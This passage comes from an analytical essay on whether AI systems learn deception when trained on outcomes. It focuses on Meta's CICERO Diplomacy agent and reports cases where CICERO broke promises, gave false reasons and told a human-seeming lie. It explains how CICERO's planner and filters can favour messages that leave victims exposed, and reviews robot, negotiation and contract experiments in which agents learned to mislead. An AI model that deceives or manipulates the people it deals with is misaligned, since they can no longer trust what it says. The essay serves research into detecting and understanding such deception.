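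However, their main definition uses the agent's own picture of the world, which may leave things out. In their example, Louis is on his way to kill his uncle when he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill him in this way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, a planner may predict France's moves without representing France's beliefs. It can intend the open border but not France's mistake, because the mistake doesn't appear in its picture of the world.

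Under the traditional definition, this planner does not deceive France, because it doesn't aim to cause a false belief. Under the 2023 definition it does, because that definition requires only an intention about France's decision. The planner has no deception module in either case, so an inspector who has confirmed that a system lacks such a module still has to test whether it has an intention.

Researchers often can't observe how an agent represents the world, so Ward and colleagues also offer a version of the test that uses only behaviour. They guarantee an outcome in the agent's actual environment and see whether the agent changes what it does. One program had learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put a coin directly in front of it, it kept running to the end of the level, so collecting the coin had not been its aim.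 Another program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once a coin was in front of it, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin.

The behavioural test gives different results for two ways of building Germany. If France starts leaving the border open after either message, a planner that can predict this will stop preferring A at once. A Germany that relies on stored averages will keep sending A until new games have raised its estimate for B, much as the first CoinRun program kept running. If we test this Germany at the moment of sending, it has no intention to open the border. If the test includes retraining, its behaviour adapts, and we would have to attribute the intention to the program and its training together. Ward and colleagues warn that their behavioural test may find intention in a very broad range of systems. They prove that it agrees with the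 main definition only for agents that respond optimally to every change and never change their behaviour unless they gain from it.

Language models are harder to test because researchers usually change the outcome by changing the prompt. In a test by Ward and colleagues, a user told GPT-4 that they thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user.

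In another example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives, but the added sentence probably made the request look more suspicious. Similarly, a sentence such as "France will leave the border open anyway" could have unwanted effects on a language model playing Germany. It would be safer to fix France's move in the game itself and let the model find out by playing.

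### Manipulation

A true message that takes advantage of someone may be easier to recognise as manipulation than as deception. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as a special case of manipulation, and manipulation need not create a false belief. For instance, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about real recent crashes. *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) started from a similar view, but its author gave that view up, partly because of Artiga and Paternotte's arguments.

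Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation in terms of incentive, intention, covertness and harm. Germany has an incentive to influence France, because its score rises when France leaves the border open. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intention if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. A planner that predicts France's moves fits this definition, but it is doubtful that a program that only looks up two averages does.

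Influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of how the system is trying to change their beliefs or behaviour. In Diplomacy, France knows that every player is trying to influence the others, but it doesn't know that Germany mentioned the fleet because doing so usually leaves the border open. Carroll and colleagues do not settle how much a person must fail to understand before the influence counts as covert.

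Whether a message harms France depends on what we compare it with. France is worse off after A than after B, because after A it is more likely to leave its border open to an attack. A may also leave France worse off than silence would, depending on how France interprets silence. Diplomacy players may take silence as a sign of a coming attack, in which case France would have been safer if Germany had said nothing.

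Carroll and colleagues see problems both with requiring intention and with dropping the requirement. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intention, and a system might influence people's minds while planning in terms that don't look like influence. The AI in Soares's story, with its network of nodes and weights, would be an example. But without intention, the definition would include a system that tried actions at random and happened on a harmful one. Carroll and colleagues mention a compromise by the philosopher Marcia Baron, who thinks that manipulators need not be aware of manipulating anyone, as long as they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how they do it. This describes the planner well, since it aims at an open border and takes no account of whether France is mistaken.

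Financial regulators also have to choose whether to require intent. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom. It would therefore be easier in the United Kingdom to prosecute someone over a trading program that had merely learned which true statements move prices in its favour.

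## What CICERO's published design shows

CICERO uses more than twenty neural networks, and Bakhtin and colleagues trained almost all of them to imitate people or to judge messages. Only the networks behind its strategy learned from playing. Branwen's argument wrongly assumes that Meta trained CICERO end to end, including the part that writes messages.

| Part of CICERO | What it learned from | Takes messages as input | Learned from game results |
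|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Messages people sent in about 40,000 games | Yes | No |
| Model of human moves | Orders people gave after talking | Yes | No |
| Model of what people plan aloud | Plans implied by people's messages | Yes | No |
| Nonsense filters | Genuine messages and corrupted copies | Yes | No |
| Value function, which produces the value estimates | Games against itself | No | Yes |

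The language model learned to produce the message a person would have sent in the same situation, and winning or losing a game did not make any sentence more likely. The value function learned from self-play without conversation, because simulating conversation in every training game would have taken too much computation. CICERO therefore has nothing like the running averages in the German example, where message A gained value because games that contained it ended well. Gains from betrayal can influence CICERO's messages only through the planner, when it writes them.

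### One message, from plan to orders

In one of the paper's examples, CICERO plays France and is stuck in a fight with England. It offers to end the fight so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy, and England replies.

CICERO first predicts what everyone will do this turn. It draws up a shortlist of 35 possible sets of orders for each player, and the model of human moves gives each set a probability in the light of the conversation. These probabilities are called the anchor policy. People sometimes depart from what their conversations suggest, especially when something else would pay better, so the planning algorithm, piKL, adjusts the anchor policy. It assumes that each player maximises

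expected value − λ × distance from the anchor policy

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the "KL" in the name), a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number λ sets how much that distance counts. A player who maximises this sum will choose each move with a probability proportional to

anchor probability × e^(value of the move / λ)

CICERO uses piKL to estimate how a message will affect other players. Suppose France can either guard its border or send its armies east, and going east is worth 0.02 more to France. If the anchor policy gives a 20% chance that France goes east, piKL predicts a 23% chance with λ = 0.1 and a 65% chance with λ = 0.01. If a message raises the anchor probability to 50%, these predictions rise to 55% and 88%.

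The value of a move depends on what the others do, so CICERO repeats the calculation 256 times for each partner. It then chooses the orders that do best against the orders it predicts for the other six players. If England agrees to the truce and offers to leave the Channel, CICERO predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat, and withdraws its own fleet. If England answers that it can't trust France, CICERO predicts an attack and sends the fleet against Edinburgh. If England demands that France also vacate Kiel and Holland, CICERO pulls back the fleet but keeps its armies where they are.

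Next, CICERO selects target orders for its partner and adds a forecast for the following turn. Bakhtin and colleagues call this set of moves an "intent", which here doesn't refer to a state of mind. The language model drafts messages to fit the intent, and several filters discard bad drafts. In live games, the nonsense filters alone rejected 53% of drafts. CICERO replans after each message, and the last plan becomes its orders.

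CICERO's planner chooses its own orders using the conversation so far, before the system generates messages about them. The choice therefore doesn't depend on how reassuring the truth about a move would sound, though another planner's choice could in principle.

A separate scheduler decides whether CICERO writes to a player. It was trained on the timing of people's messages and doesn't take CICERO's plan as input, so a planned attack can't cause it to withhold a message. Meta added a rule that made CICERO try to write to a player whenever its first plan of the turn involved cooperating with them, but no similar rule for planned attacks.

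### Values learned without promises

The first condition for Branwen's argument is that the value estimates count gains from the speaker's own later betrayals. Bakhtin and colleagues did not test this, but it can be inferred from how they trained the value function.

During self-play, copies of the program chose their moves using a version of the rule above, with λ = 0.03 and an anchor policy learned from people. After each turn, training moved the estimated value of a position towards the average value of the positions that could follow it. The estimate for a position therefore rose if it often led to the capture of a supply centre.

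Suppose Germany faces an open French border, where attacking is worth 0.50 and keeping the peace 0.30, and people in Germany's place attack only 10% of the time. The difference of 0.20 multiplies the odds of an attack by e^(0.20/0.03), or almost 800, so the copies attack about 99% of the time. The estimate for an open border then settles close to 0.50. If attacking gained only 0.02, the copies would attack about 18% of the time, and human restraint would still shape the estimate.

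These attacks were captures of badly defended territory, not betrayals, because the copies never promised each other anything. But the value function has no input for promises, so it gives the same estimate whether or not CICERO has just assured France that it will keep the peace. It can learn from the board that people fight back when attacked, but not that they fight back harder after a broken promise.

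*Should I Trust You?* provides some indirect support. It uses CICERO's value function to calculate how much a proposer would gain if the recipient followed the proposal while the proposer carried out a different plan. A classifier combined this value with the message text and two other values: how much the recipient would gain if the proposer kept their word, and how much the recipient would lose if the proposer broke it. The classifier caught 19 of 80 lies in a sample of 1,000 messages between people, with one false alarm. Because it also used the text, the values alone don't account for this result.

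In the false alarm, the player controlling Germany had offered Russia a deal and could have made a short-term gain by betraying Russia. CICERO's values reflected that potential gain, even though the player kept the agreement.

### Asking for the most useful move

The second condition was that the speaker's choice of words depends on the value estimates. In CICERO, the strongest connection between the two is the way it selects its partner's half of the intent.

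CICERO first considers only orders that its partner might plausibly give. A set of orders qualifies if it is at least a tenth as likely as the most likely set, both in piKL's prediction and in the model of the plans people state. CICERO then chooses the qualifying set with the highest expected value for itself, assuming that it carries out its own plan.

Suppose CICERO is playing Germany, and France will guard the border with probability 60%, send its armies east with probability 20%, or make a blunder with probability 2%. These moves are worth 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60 to Germany, respectively. The blunder falls below the 6% threshold, so CICERO chooses the move east, and the language model might write to France that Italy looks weak. This calculation doesn't refer to a false belief or a broken agreement, but the move is worth 0.50 only because Germany can attack across the open border on the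 next turn.

This is close to what Branwen described, although the message here is a proposal rather than a statement of fact. The selection is also strong, since CICERO chooses the best plausible option each time it makes such a plan.

The designers wanted proposals that would benefit both sides, and the plausibility rule helps because piKL gives more probability to moves that are good for the player making them. However, whether going east is good for France depends on what Germany is expected to do. CICERO predicts how others will respond by modeling players, itself included, with a λ drawn from six values between 0.001 and 0.3. It uses a λ of 0.003 when choosing its own orders.

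Suppose the conversation has made an attack 100 times less likely than keeping the peace, but the attack would gain 0.20. A player would attack about 2% of the time with λ = 0.3 and almost always with λ = 0.003.

Noam Brown, one of CICERO's makers, explained this choice in an online comment. In anonymous games, people can reasonably assume that any opponent might retaliate when wronged, so CICERO benefits from a reputation for retaliation without having to retaliate. In effect, CICERO predicts that France will trust Germany more than it should, given how Germany actually chooses its moves. France made the same kind of mistake when it heard message A.

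### Eight drafts, three discarded

Value also affects how CICERO words its messages. Because CICERO bases its messages on its real plans, it could easily tell France which French territory it is about to attack. To prevent such leaks, Bakhtin and colleagues added a filter that they describe as choosing messages to "influence the partner's policy to be beneficial to the agent".

The filter compares eight draft messages. For each one, CICERO adds the draft to the conversation, predicts again what the partner will do, and calculates the expected value of its own planned orders given that prediction. If the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.007 of a game's score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, it drops the worst three and sends one of the other five at random. The researchers set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time.

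This is weak selection. Choosing among five drafts instead of eight makes any particular draft at most 8/5, or 1.6, times as likely. Measured as information, that is at most

log₂(8/5) ≈ 0.68 bits

where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Averaged over all messages, it comes to 0.15 × 0.68, or about 0.10 bits. Picking the single best of eight drafts every time could use up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits per message.

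Still, the filter acts when the wording matters most, so a fraction of a bit can raise a player's expected score. In the German example, messages A and B differ by 0.08, far above the threshold. If four drafts resemble A and four resemble B, the filter will reject three of the B drafts. The chance of sending A then rises from 50% to 80%, and Germany's expected score rises from 0.40 to 0.424, which is 60% of what Germany would gain by always sending A. If only one of the eight drafts resembles A, the chance of sending A rises less, from 12.5% to 20%.

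Experts preferred the accepted drafts to the rejected ones 62% of the time, which suggests that the filter worked roughly as intended. It is unclear whether it helped CICERO win more games. In simulated games against six copies of CICERO, a version without intents or filters averaged 14.5%, compared with 14.3% for the ordinary version. Against six programs that only imitated people, it did slightly better, with 35.5% to the ordinary version's 32.0%, probably because it sent more messages. Simulated partners may react to wording very differently from people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* criticises the original evaluation for looking only at whether CICERO won.

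Through both connections, a message can change CICERO's calculation only by changing what the partner is likely to do this turn. The value of the resulting position may depend on an attack many turns away, but a friendly message gets no credit for the trust it slowly builds. For example, CICERO can lead France into opening its border now, but it has no way to calculate that five years of kindness would make France careless in the sixth.

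### Omissions learned from people

CICERO can also leave out an inconvenient fact without calculating the value of omitting it. In another example from the paper, it plays England and plans to convoy an army to Norway and to move into the Barents Sea against Russia. It tells Germany about both moves, but it tells Russia only about the army and asks whether that would be a problem.

CICERO's misleading messages most likely came from imitation. Diplomacy players seldom warn a neighbour before attacking, and the language model learned what players planning an attack tend to write.

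Game results may have influenced the language model indirectly. During training, the model received each player's rating, which depends on past results. In play, Meta set this input to the highest of five levels so that the model would imitate roughly the top 20% of players. If strong players are good at choosing truths that leave their neighbours exposed, CICERO could have learned to do the same by imitating them. Bakhtin and colleagues did not test this, but it would be selection by results without any value estimate, as with the programs that spread because they happened to send message A.

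### How much a promise weighs

The third condition was that nothing binds the speaker's later moves to its earlier words. In CICERO something does, but only loosely. It gives the orders with the highest total of

expected value + 0.003 × ln(probability of those orders given the conversation)

The probability comes from the model of human moves. A promise therefore lowers it only to the extent that people who have made similar promises are less likely to make the move.

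If a promise makes an attack 100 times less likely, the formula lowers the attack's value by 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014. That penalty is about a tenth of the average score in a seven-player game, which is 0.143. Germany needed a penalty above 0.20 to give up its attack on France. The formula would produce a penalty that large only if the promise made the attack about 10²⁹ times less likely.

Much smaller gains would outweigh the loss of 0.014. The league scored players by the squares of their supply centres, so if a game is about to end with Germany on 8 centres and the other players on 6, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3, Germany's share is 64/184, or 0.348. Taking one centre from a player with five would raise it to 81/192, or 0.422. That gain of 0.074 is more than five times what Germany would lose by breaking its promise.

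A promise can also keep an attack off CICERO's shortlist. CICERO starts with up to 60 candidate sets of orders, half from the model of human moves and half from a strategy network that doesn't use the conversation. It then keeps the 35 that are most likely given what the players have said, so it may drop an attack that clashes badly with the conversation, however much the attack would gain.

There was a good reason to keep the weight low, because if CICERO had followed its conversations closely, anyone could have steered it by pretending that it had made a promise. In one test, the model of human moves gave a 94% probability to England convoying an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, and the model switched to Belgium with a probability of 85%. CICERO also kept no record of what it had actually promised,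 which a heavier penalty for breaking real promises would have required.

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model its effect on relationships over the course of a game. CICERO therefore could not plan a long campaign to win an ally's trust, and it did not weigh the loss of that trust when deciding whether to attack.

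### Matching words to plans

CICERO's honesty depends largely on how Meta labelled its training data. The language model learned to write from a plan by training on messages paired with the plans behind them. The orders players eventually gave would have been poor labels, because some players had lied and others had changed their minds. Meta therefore trained another model to infer which orders a conversation suggested, and used its predictions as labels. If a player promised to stay out of Belgium and then attacked it, the label would ideally be a plan to stay out. The language model could then learn, even from a lie, to make that promise when it planned to stay out.

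The labelling model had to learn from honest players. To find them, the researchers estimated how likely someone was to begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", then removed the 5% of turns where this was most likely. In a test on 194 messages, the final model's labels contained the orders mentioned in the message 97% of the time, compared with 93% without this filtering.

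The method is best at finding lies about the current turn. If a player sincerely promises peace but attacks two turns later, the complaint comes too late to count against the turn when they made the promise.

Experts judged that 117 of 126 unfiltered messages from CICERO fitted its plan. One filter checked for contradictions by calculating how likely CICERO's planned orders seemed before and after each draft message, and rejected drafts that made them noticeably less likely. The researchers set the filter's threshold using 1,013 messages from games against people, 20 of which contradicted the plan. The filter caught 13 of these 20, or 65%, and also rejected 24% of the other messages. Because the sample contained so few contradictions, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

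When CICERO is about to attack, this filter tends to reject reassurances that make the attack seem less likely, while the value filter tends to reject messages that reveal it. Drafts about something else are the most likely to pass both.

CICERO could also say something false because its plan was out of date. To keep up with five-minute turns, Meta used a separate machine for each conversation and another to update the orders. News from Turkey did not interrupt a message that CICERO was writing to Russia, so the message might describe a plan that the other machine had already dropped. Such a mistake need not benefit CICERO.

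### Plans for the next turn

An intent also includes orders for the following turn, so that CICERO can discuss what it will do next. To save time, CICERO took these orders from the model of the plans people state in conversation, instead of using the planner. It used the most likely continuation given the orders already chosen for the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues reasoned that finding the best future moves mattered less because the future position was so uncertain.

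That model learned from the plans that people's messages implied, whether or not people carried out those plans. Suppose CICERO is playing Germany and is moving an army to the Ruhr this turn, during a friendly conversation with France. People in such conversations rarely announce an attack for next year, so the forecast may well be that the army will stay in the Ruhr. The language model can then assure France that the army isn't going any further, and this assurance matches the intent.

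The filter for contradictions does not prevent this, because it checks only the current turn's orders. Next turn, if France has left its border open, the planner will compare 0.50 for attacking with 0.30 for keeping the peace. It will not use the old forecast, and the assurance will affect its decision only through the shortlist and the weight of 0.003.

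## What CICERO's games show

Meta released transcripts of CICERO's league games, and other researchers searched them for broken promises. They found several, but it is harder to establish whether CICERO planned any of them.

### The North Sea

In game 438141, CICERO played France. It talked with Germany about which of them should move into the North Sea, off England's east coast, and then told England that it would help if anyone invaded there. Once England was reassured, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack, writing, "England thinks I'm supporting him." CICERO won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

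*AI Deception*, a 2023 preprint published in *Patterns* in 2024, calls this premeditated deception because CICERO made a promise it never intended to keep. In a summary of the paper, Park, Goldstein and colleagues argue that CICERO can't have just changed its mind, since it had already planned with Germany to betray England when it allied with England.

The order of the messages rules out the most innocent explanation, that CICERO promised to help England and only later considered an attack. But premeditation also requires a settled plan. Park and colleagues write that CICERO and Germany had already decided on the invasion when CICERO approached England. According to *We need to talk about Cicero*, CICERO had only asked Germany which of them should advance. It could have asked this while following a plan that it dropped a moment later.

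CICERO could have produced the remark about what England thinks even if nothing in the planner represented England's beliefs, although the remark sounds like a confession and seems to require some grasp of England's mistaken belief. CICERO's language model received all of its conversations as input, so it had the text of the promise to England when it wrote to Germany. It had also learned from millions of messages between people, who presumably say this sort of thing to fellow conspirators.

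### Other charges

*AI Deception* describes three more cases. In one, CICERO played France and agreed with England to keep a zone demilitarised, then soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England. CICERO could easily have changed its plan in between, although it didn't tell England.

In another case, CICERO played Austria and attacked a human Russia with whom it had a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, CICERO answered that it had expected Russia to take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then stab Austria. This answer is weak evidence of the real reason, because the planner passes moves to the language model without the reasons for them, and Bakhtin and colleagues list explaining its own actions among the things CICERO could not control well. The language model most likely wrote what a person would say after a stab.

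CICERO's plainest falsehood was unrelated to its moves in the game. After its servers failed for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. *AI Deception* suggests that this answer may have helped CICERO by making it seem human. That may be true, but imitation is enough to explain the answer, since people who disappear from online games give such excuses. The check for contradictions would not have caught the falsehood, because it compares messages only with planned orders.

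*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* adds a subtler example from a recorded game, in which CICERO's message matched its planned move but probably gave a false reason for it. Playing Turkey, CICERO told a human ally that it was moving a fleet into the Black Sea to support the ally's attack on Romania. It did plan that move, but it was already supporting the attack from Bulgaria, so the fleet probably had another purpose.

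### The team's defence

In statements made mostly around the time of its release, CICERO's makers said that it sometimes changed its plans and occasionally contradicted them by mistake. Some of the team also said that lying didn't help CICERO. Goff, the former world champion, told Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that CICERO played better when it didn't lie, and that the language model first had to overcome all the human lying in its training data. According to Goff, more truthful versions did better even though they sometimes told players that CICERO was about to attack them. He said that CICERO had learned not to volunteer information but would usually answer a direct question honestly.

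If Goff is right that CICERO loses nothing by warning its victim, it has little to gain by choosing reassuring words, and Branwen's argument hardly applies to it. But Goff gave no figures, and CICERO's designers thought such warnings harmful enough to build a filter against them.

*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Adam Lerer, another member of the team, who gave a different reason for abandoning deception. He wrote that CICERO "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying", meaning that it was bad at judging how much a lie would damage later cooperation. This is a good reason not to let a program lie, but it also applies to breaking promises, which CICERO continued to do, because a broken promise can damage later cooperation too.

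### Three explanations for one promise

CICERO's promise to England has at least three possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. CICERO's plan may have changed between messages, the promise may have contradicted its plan without the filters catching it, or CICERO may have favoured the promise because of what it stood to gain.

| Explanation | CICERO's plan when it wrote to England | What many replays of the turn should show |
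|---|---|---|
| Replanning | Support England | The plan often changes between messages |
| Slip past the filters | Attack with Germany | CICERO rarely makes the promise |
| Selection by payoff | Either | CICERO makes the promise less often if England's trust gains it nothing |

For replanning to be the explanation, CICERO must have changed its plan twice, from attacking England to supporting it and back again. It could have done so because it recalculated after every message. Suppose attacking is worth 0.004 more than supporting England, and the conversation with England makes support ten times as likely relative to an attack. CICERO then adds 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007, to the score for support, which is enough to change its plan. A message from Germany could then change it back. If attacking were worth 0.05 more, the conversation would have to make support about 17 million times as likely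 to change the plan. Two changes are therefore plausible if the plans were almost equally good, or if the messages changed what CICERO expected England and Germany to do.

*We need to talk about Cicero* accepts that this reading is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception, since England loses out either way. That is a fair point about how England should judge CICERO, but the difference matters for finding the cause, because a better contradiction filter would not stop CICERO from replanning.

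If the false promise to England was a slip, it required only one mistake. CICERO planned to attack throughout, told Germany so, and sent England a message that contradicted the plan. In the test of the contradiction filter, 7 of 20 contradictory messages got through, along with about 755 others that were fine, so roughly 0.9% of the messages that passed were contradictory. At that rate, the 5,277 messages CICERO sent in the league would include about 50 that contradicted its plan, or slightly more than one per game. The test sample was small, and the real number could easily be half or double that. Still, anyone searching the forty games for false promises should expect to find some that were simply errors.

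The filter may also have been less likely to flag this promise as a contradiction because it was conditional. CICERO offered help *if* anyone invaded, but its intents were lists of moves and could not represent a condition.

The filter that compares drafts by value can't explain the promise to England by itself, because CICERO's drafts start from its actual plan. But if a draft is already wrong or will soon be out of date, the filter may select it. A false promise of help makes England less likely to guard against France and Germany, so it should score well if CICERO plans to attack. False statements that hurt CICERO should score badly, and the filter will tend to remove them. So even if the language model makes its mistakes at random, the ones that reach other players will be skewed towards those that benefit CICERO. This only slightly weakens the defence that its lies were accidents, because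 the filter selects weakly.

A transcript contains messages and orders, but not the plan behind each message or the drafts that CICERO rejected, so it can't show which explanation is right. CICERO's victory doesn't show this either, because CICERO would have benefited from England's trust under all three explanations. Researchers could learn more by running the published code from the same position many times and recording the plans and drafts. They could then recalculate the scores with the attack on England ruled out and see whether CICERO still favoured the promise.

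Full premeditation, in which CICERO built a fake alliance over several turns, is the least likely reading, because it couldn't plan its messages that far ahead. Within a single turn, it could plan an attack and prefer a message because it left the victim exposed. That is close to what Park and colleagues describe, but the planner would be predicting England's moves rather than what England believed.

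### Counting broken promises

Park and colleagues chose their examples because they looked like deception, so the examples can't show how often CICERO broke its word. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* measured this in 24 new games, with two to four people in each and CICERO playing the remaining countries. The people played for more than 200 hours in total and exchanged 27,665 messages with CICERO. Unlike the league players, they knew they were facing a program, though not which countries it controlled.

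To compare players' promises with their orders by computer, the researchers converted ordinary English into abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who does what to whom. If England writes to Germany "I will support you there", the annotation has to specify which English unit will support which German unit, and where. Annotators worked through 8,878 utterances from earlier games, and about half of the utterances contained no move. The researchers then trained a parser on these annotations and applied it to the new games.

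The researchers counted a commitment as broken if a player said they would make a move, or agreed to make it, and then gave different orders for any reason. If Germany agrees to move to Sweden but goes to Denmark to stop a French attack, and doesn't tell England, this counts as much as a planned lie.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
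| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| People to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

CICERO broke its word about half as often per message as people did, but it also wrote about twice as much. Per player in each game, CICERO broke about 1.3 commitments and people broke about 1.4, so most of the difference disappears. CICERO's lower rate per message may be partly due to a lot of harmless chatter.

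The counts are also rough. The researchers checked about 4,800 messages by hand and found that only 20 of the 39 the detector had flagged were broken commitments, and that it had missed another eight. The comparison between people and CICERO is still valid if the detector makes the same errors with both. But its errors may differ, because the parser sometimes wrongly read moves into short answers such as "Sure", and people and CICERO may not give such answers equally often.

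People also labelled their own messages as they sent them, marking as lies 273 messages to CICERO (about 5% of what they sent it) and 45 to other people (about 2%). In a sample from four games, experts identified 16 deceptive messages, but the senders had marked only three as lies. Senders may have mislabelled some of the other 13. According to the researchers, they wrote others honestly and later decided to break their word. Lewis's defence of CICERO, that it sometimes changes its mind, therefore also applies to some of the people it played.

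People nevertheless thought that 14.4% of CICERO's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were poor judges of lying, since they spotted only five lies in the 2,276 messages that people sent one another. They were much better at telling which players were programs, so they may have distrusted CICERO because it was a machine. They could also have noticed something that the count of broken commitments leaves out.

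The count covers only specific moves in the current turn, where CICERO's design does the most to make its messages match its plans. It leaves out false promises of alliance, deception that builds up over a long conversation, and any true statement that leaves another player exposed. If Germany says its fleet is going to Denmark, sends it there and attacks France a turn later, it has broken no commitment. A low rate is therefore evidence that CICERO seldom lied about its next move, but it is almost no evidence of whether CICERO chose its true statements for the advantage they would bring.

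### How much the talking mattered

Choosing messages by their payoff is only worthwhile if messages change what other players do. To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before each round of negotiation, and recorded CICERO's intents for comparison. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient adopted the suggested move and hadn't already planned it.

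People and CICERO both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages. People's suggestions to other people succeeded 21.1% of the time, while CICERO's succeeded 10.9% of the time. CICERO was harder to persuade, and adopted 8.6% of people's suggestions. CICERO's words seem to have had less effect than a person's would, which left it less to gain from choosing them well. But this test could miss the effect of a reassuring message, because a player who leaves a border unguarded in response may not change any orders.

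CICERO won 20 of the 24 games anyway. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* also reports 180 games between copies of CICERO, played to test whether it needed to talk to win. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, those three could write freely, send only messages about moves, or send random messages from old human games.

The best of these conditions, messages about moves, gave a player 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did, but the 95% interval ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so even these messages were not measurably better than random ones. Playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 more supply centres.

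In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, one of the researchers, called CICERO's messages "garbage" because they repeat what Diplomacy players have said before and don't reflect what CICERO is doing. His own team's figures don't support the second reason, since CICERO rarely broke a specific commitment. The games with restricted messages make it unlikely that CICERO won mainly through clever deception, because its tactics were strong enough to win without it. Well-chosen words may still have given it a small advantage, though, and those games had no human players, who might respond to a friendly message in ways that a copy of CICERO doesn't.

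### Bait, switch and edge

Some of the same researchers later built the lie classifier in *Should I Trust You?*. The classifier starts from a proposal, in which one player asks another to make certain moves and may promise moves in return. It then takes three numbers, called bait, switch and edge, from CICERO's value function.

Suppose Germany asks France to send its armies east and promises to keep the peace. France can expect 0.15 of the final score if it stays at home, 0.25 if it goes east and Germany keeps its promise, and 0.05 if it goes east and Germany attacks. As before, attacking is worth 0.50 to Germany if the border is open and 0.20 if it is guarded.

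- **Bait** is what France gains by accepting if Germany is honest: 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10.
- **Switch** is what France loses if it accepts and Germany attacks: 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20.
- **Edge** is what Germany, if it attacks, gains from France's acceptance: 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30.

An offer with all three numbers well above zero is attractive, dangerous to accept and profitable to betray. In a test on messages between people, the classifier found only 24% of the lies but raised just one false alarm. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model, found 55% when given the message, the position and the orders CICERO predicted for the sender. However, it flagged almost half of all messages, and fewer than one in ten of those were lies. The researchers also tried their method on Meta's large collection of games, which had no labels for lies, and had people check the flagged messages against the senders' final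 orders. About 73% of those messages were deceptive.

These results suggest that payoffs contain useful information about deception, but they don't show how much, because the classifier also used the text. The numbers also measure a player's incentive to deceive, not whether the player does so. Germany's offer has the same bait, switch and edge whether Germany means to attack or to keep the peace, and many honest alliances in Diplomacy leave one side open to a betrayal that would benefit the other.

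A measure of temptation is still useful to a player in France's position. It doesn't require the other player to have any deceptive thoughts, so France could use it as a warning even about a Germany that consists of two stored averages. France could also calculate it early enough to guard the border before an attack.

The method can't yet assess the messages that matter most for Branwen's argument, because it needs an explicit proposal. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal that the researchers could turn into moves. "My fleet is going to Denmark" proposes no move for France, so the method can't calculate bait, switch or edge.

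## Training experiments in which nobody asked for deception

CICERO can't show whether rewarding results alone produces deception, because game results weren't used to train the part that writes its messages. In other experiments, researchers rewarded systems only for results and then checked whether the systems misled anyone. We learn most from such an experiment if the system was honest to begin with and stays honest when misleading others gains it nothing, but few experiments have checked both.

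### Robots, negotiators and contracts

Some of the clearest early evidence comes from robots without language. In 2009 Sara Mitri, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller described robots that searched an arena for food and could emit a blue light visible to other robots. The researchers gave the light no meaning. They scored the robots on foraging and bred each new generation from the best ones. Within a few generations the robots found food quickly, while still flashing at random. Because they gathered at the food, the light was brightest there, which led competitors to it. In later generations, robots that flashed less near food did better, and the light became a much poorer guide to where food was.

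The robots never completely stopped flashing near food. As the light became less informative, other robots gained less from following it, so a robot lost less by flashing. No robot in the first generation hid food, so selection by results alone produced the hiding. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) describes a 2007 experiment in which competing teams of robots went further and evolved deceptive signals that harmed their opponents.

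In 2017 Mike Lewis and his colleagues trained programs to divide a few books, hats and balls by chatting in English. Neither side could see how much each item was worth to the other. The programs first imitated thousands of human negotiations, then bargained with each other for points. Some showed interest in an item that was worthless to them, then later gave it up as a "compromise". Nobody had rewarded this tactic directly, but people bargain this way too, so the programs may have learned it from the human dialogues, and training for points may only have made it more common.

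János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind studied broken promises in Diplomacy in 2022. Two agents could agree on a contract that limited the moves each would make, but they didn't chat. Agents that the researchers built to break contracts for gain did better than agents that always kept them. Other agents then began to punish offenders. Some refused to negotiate with them again, and some also tried to lower their score for the rest of the game.

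Finally, the researchers let an agent learn when to break contracts it had made with the players that punished betrayal most harshly. It kept more than 99.7% of its contracts, breaking them only when the immediate gain was large and its partner was badly placed to retaliate. This gave it a slight edge. The punishment worked much like the betrayal penalty in the German example, except that the other players imposed it, not the designers. The experiment can't show whether betrayal emerges by itself, because the researchers built in the agent's ability to break contracts and training determined only when it did so. It also doesn't test whether the prospect of betrayal affects what an agent says beforehand.

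### The lumberjack

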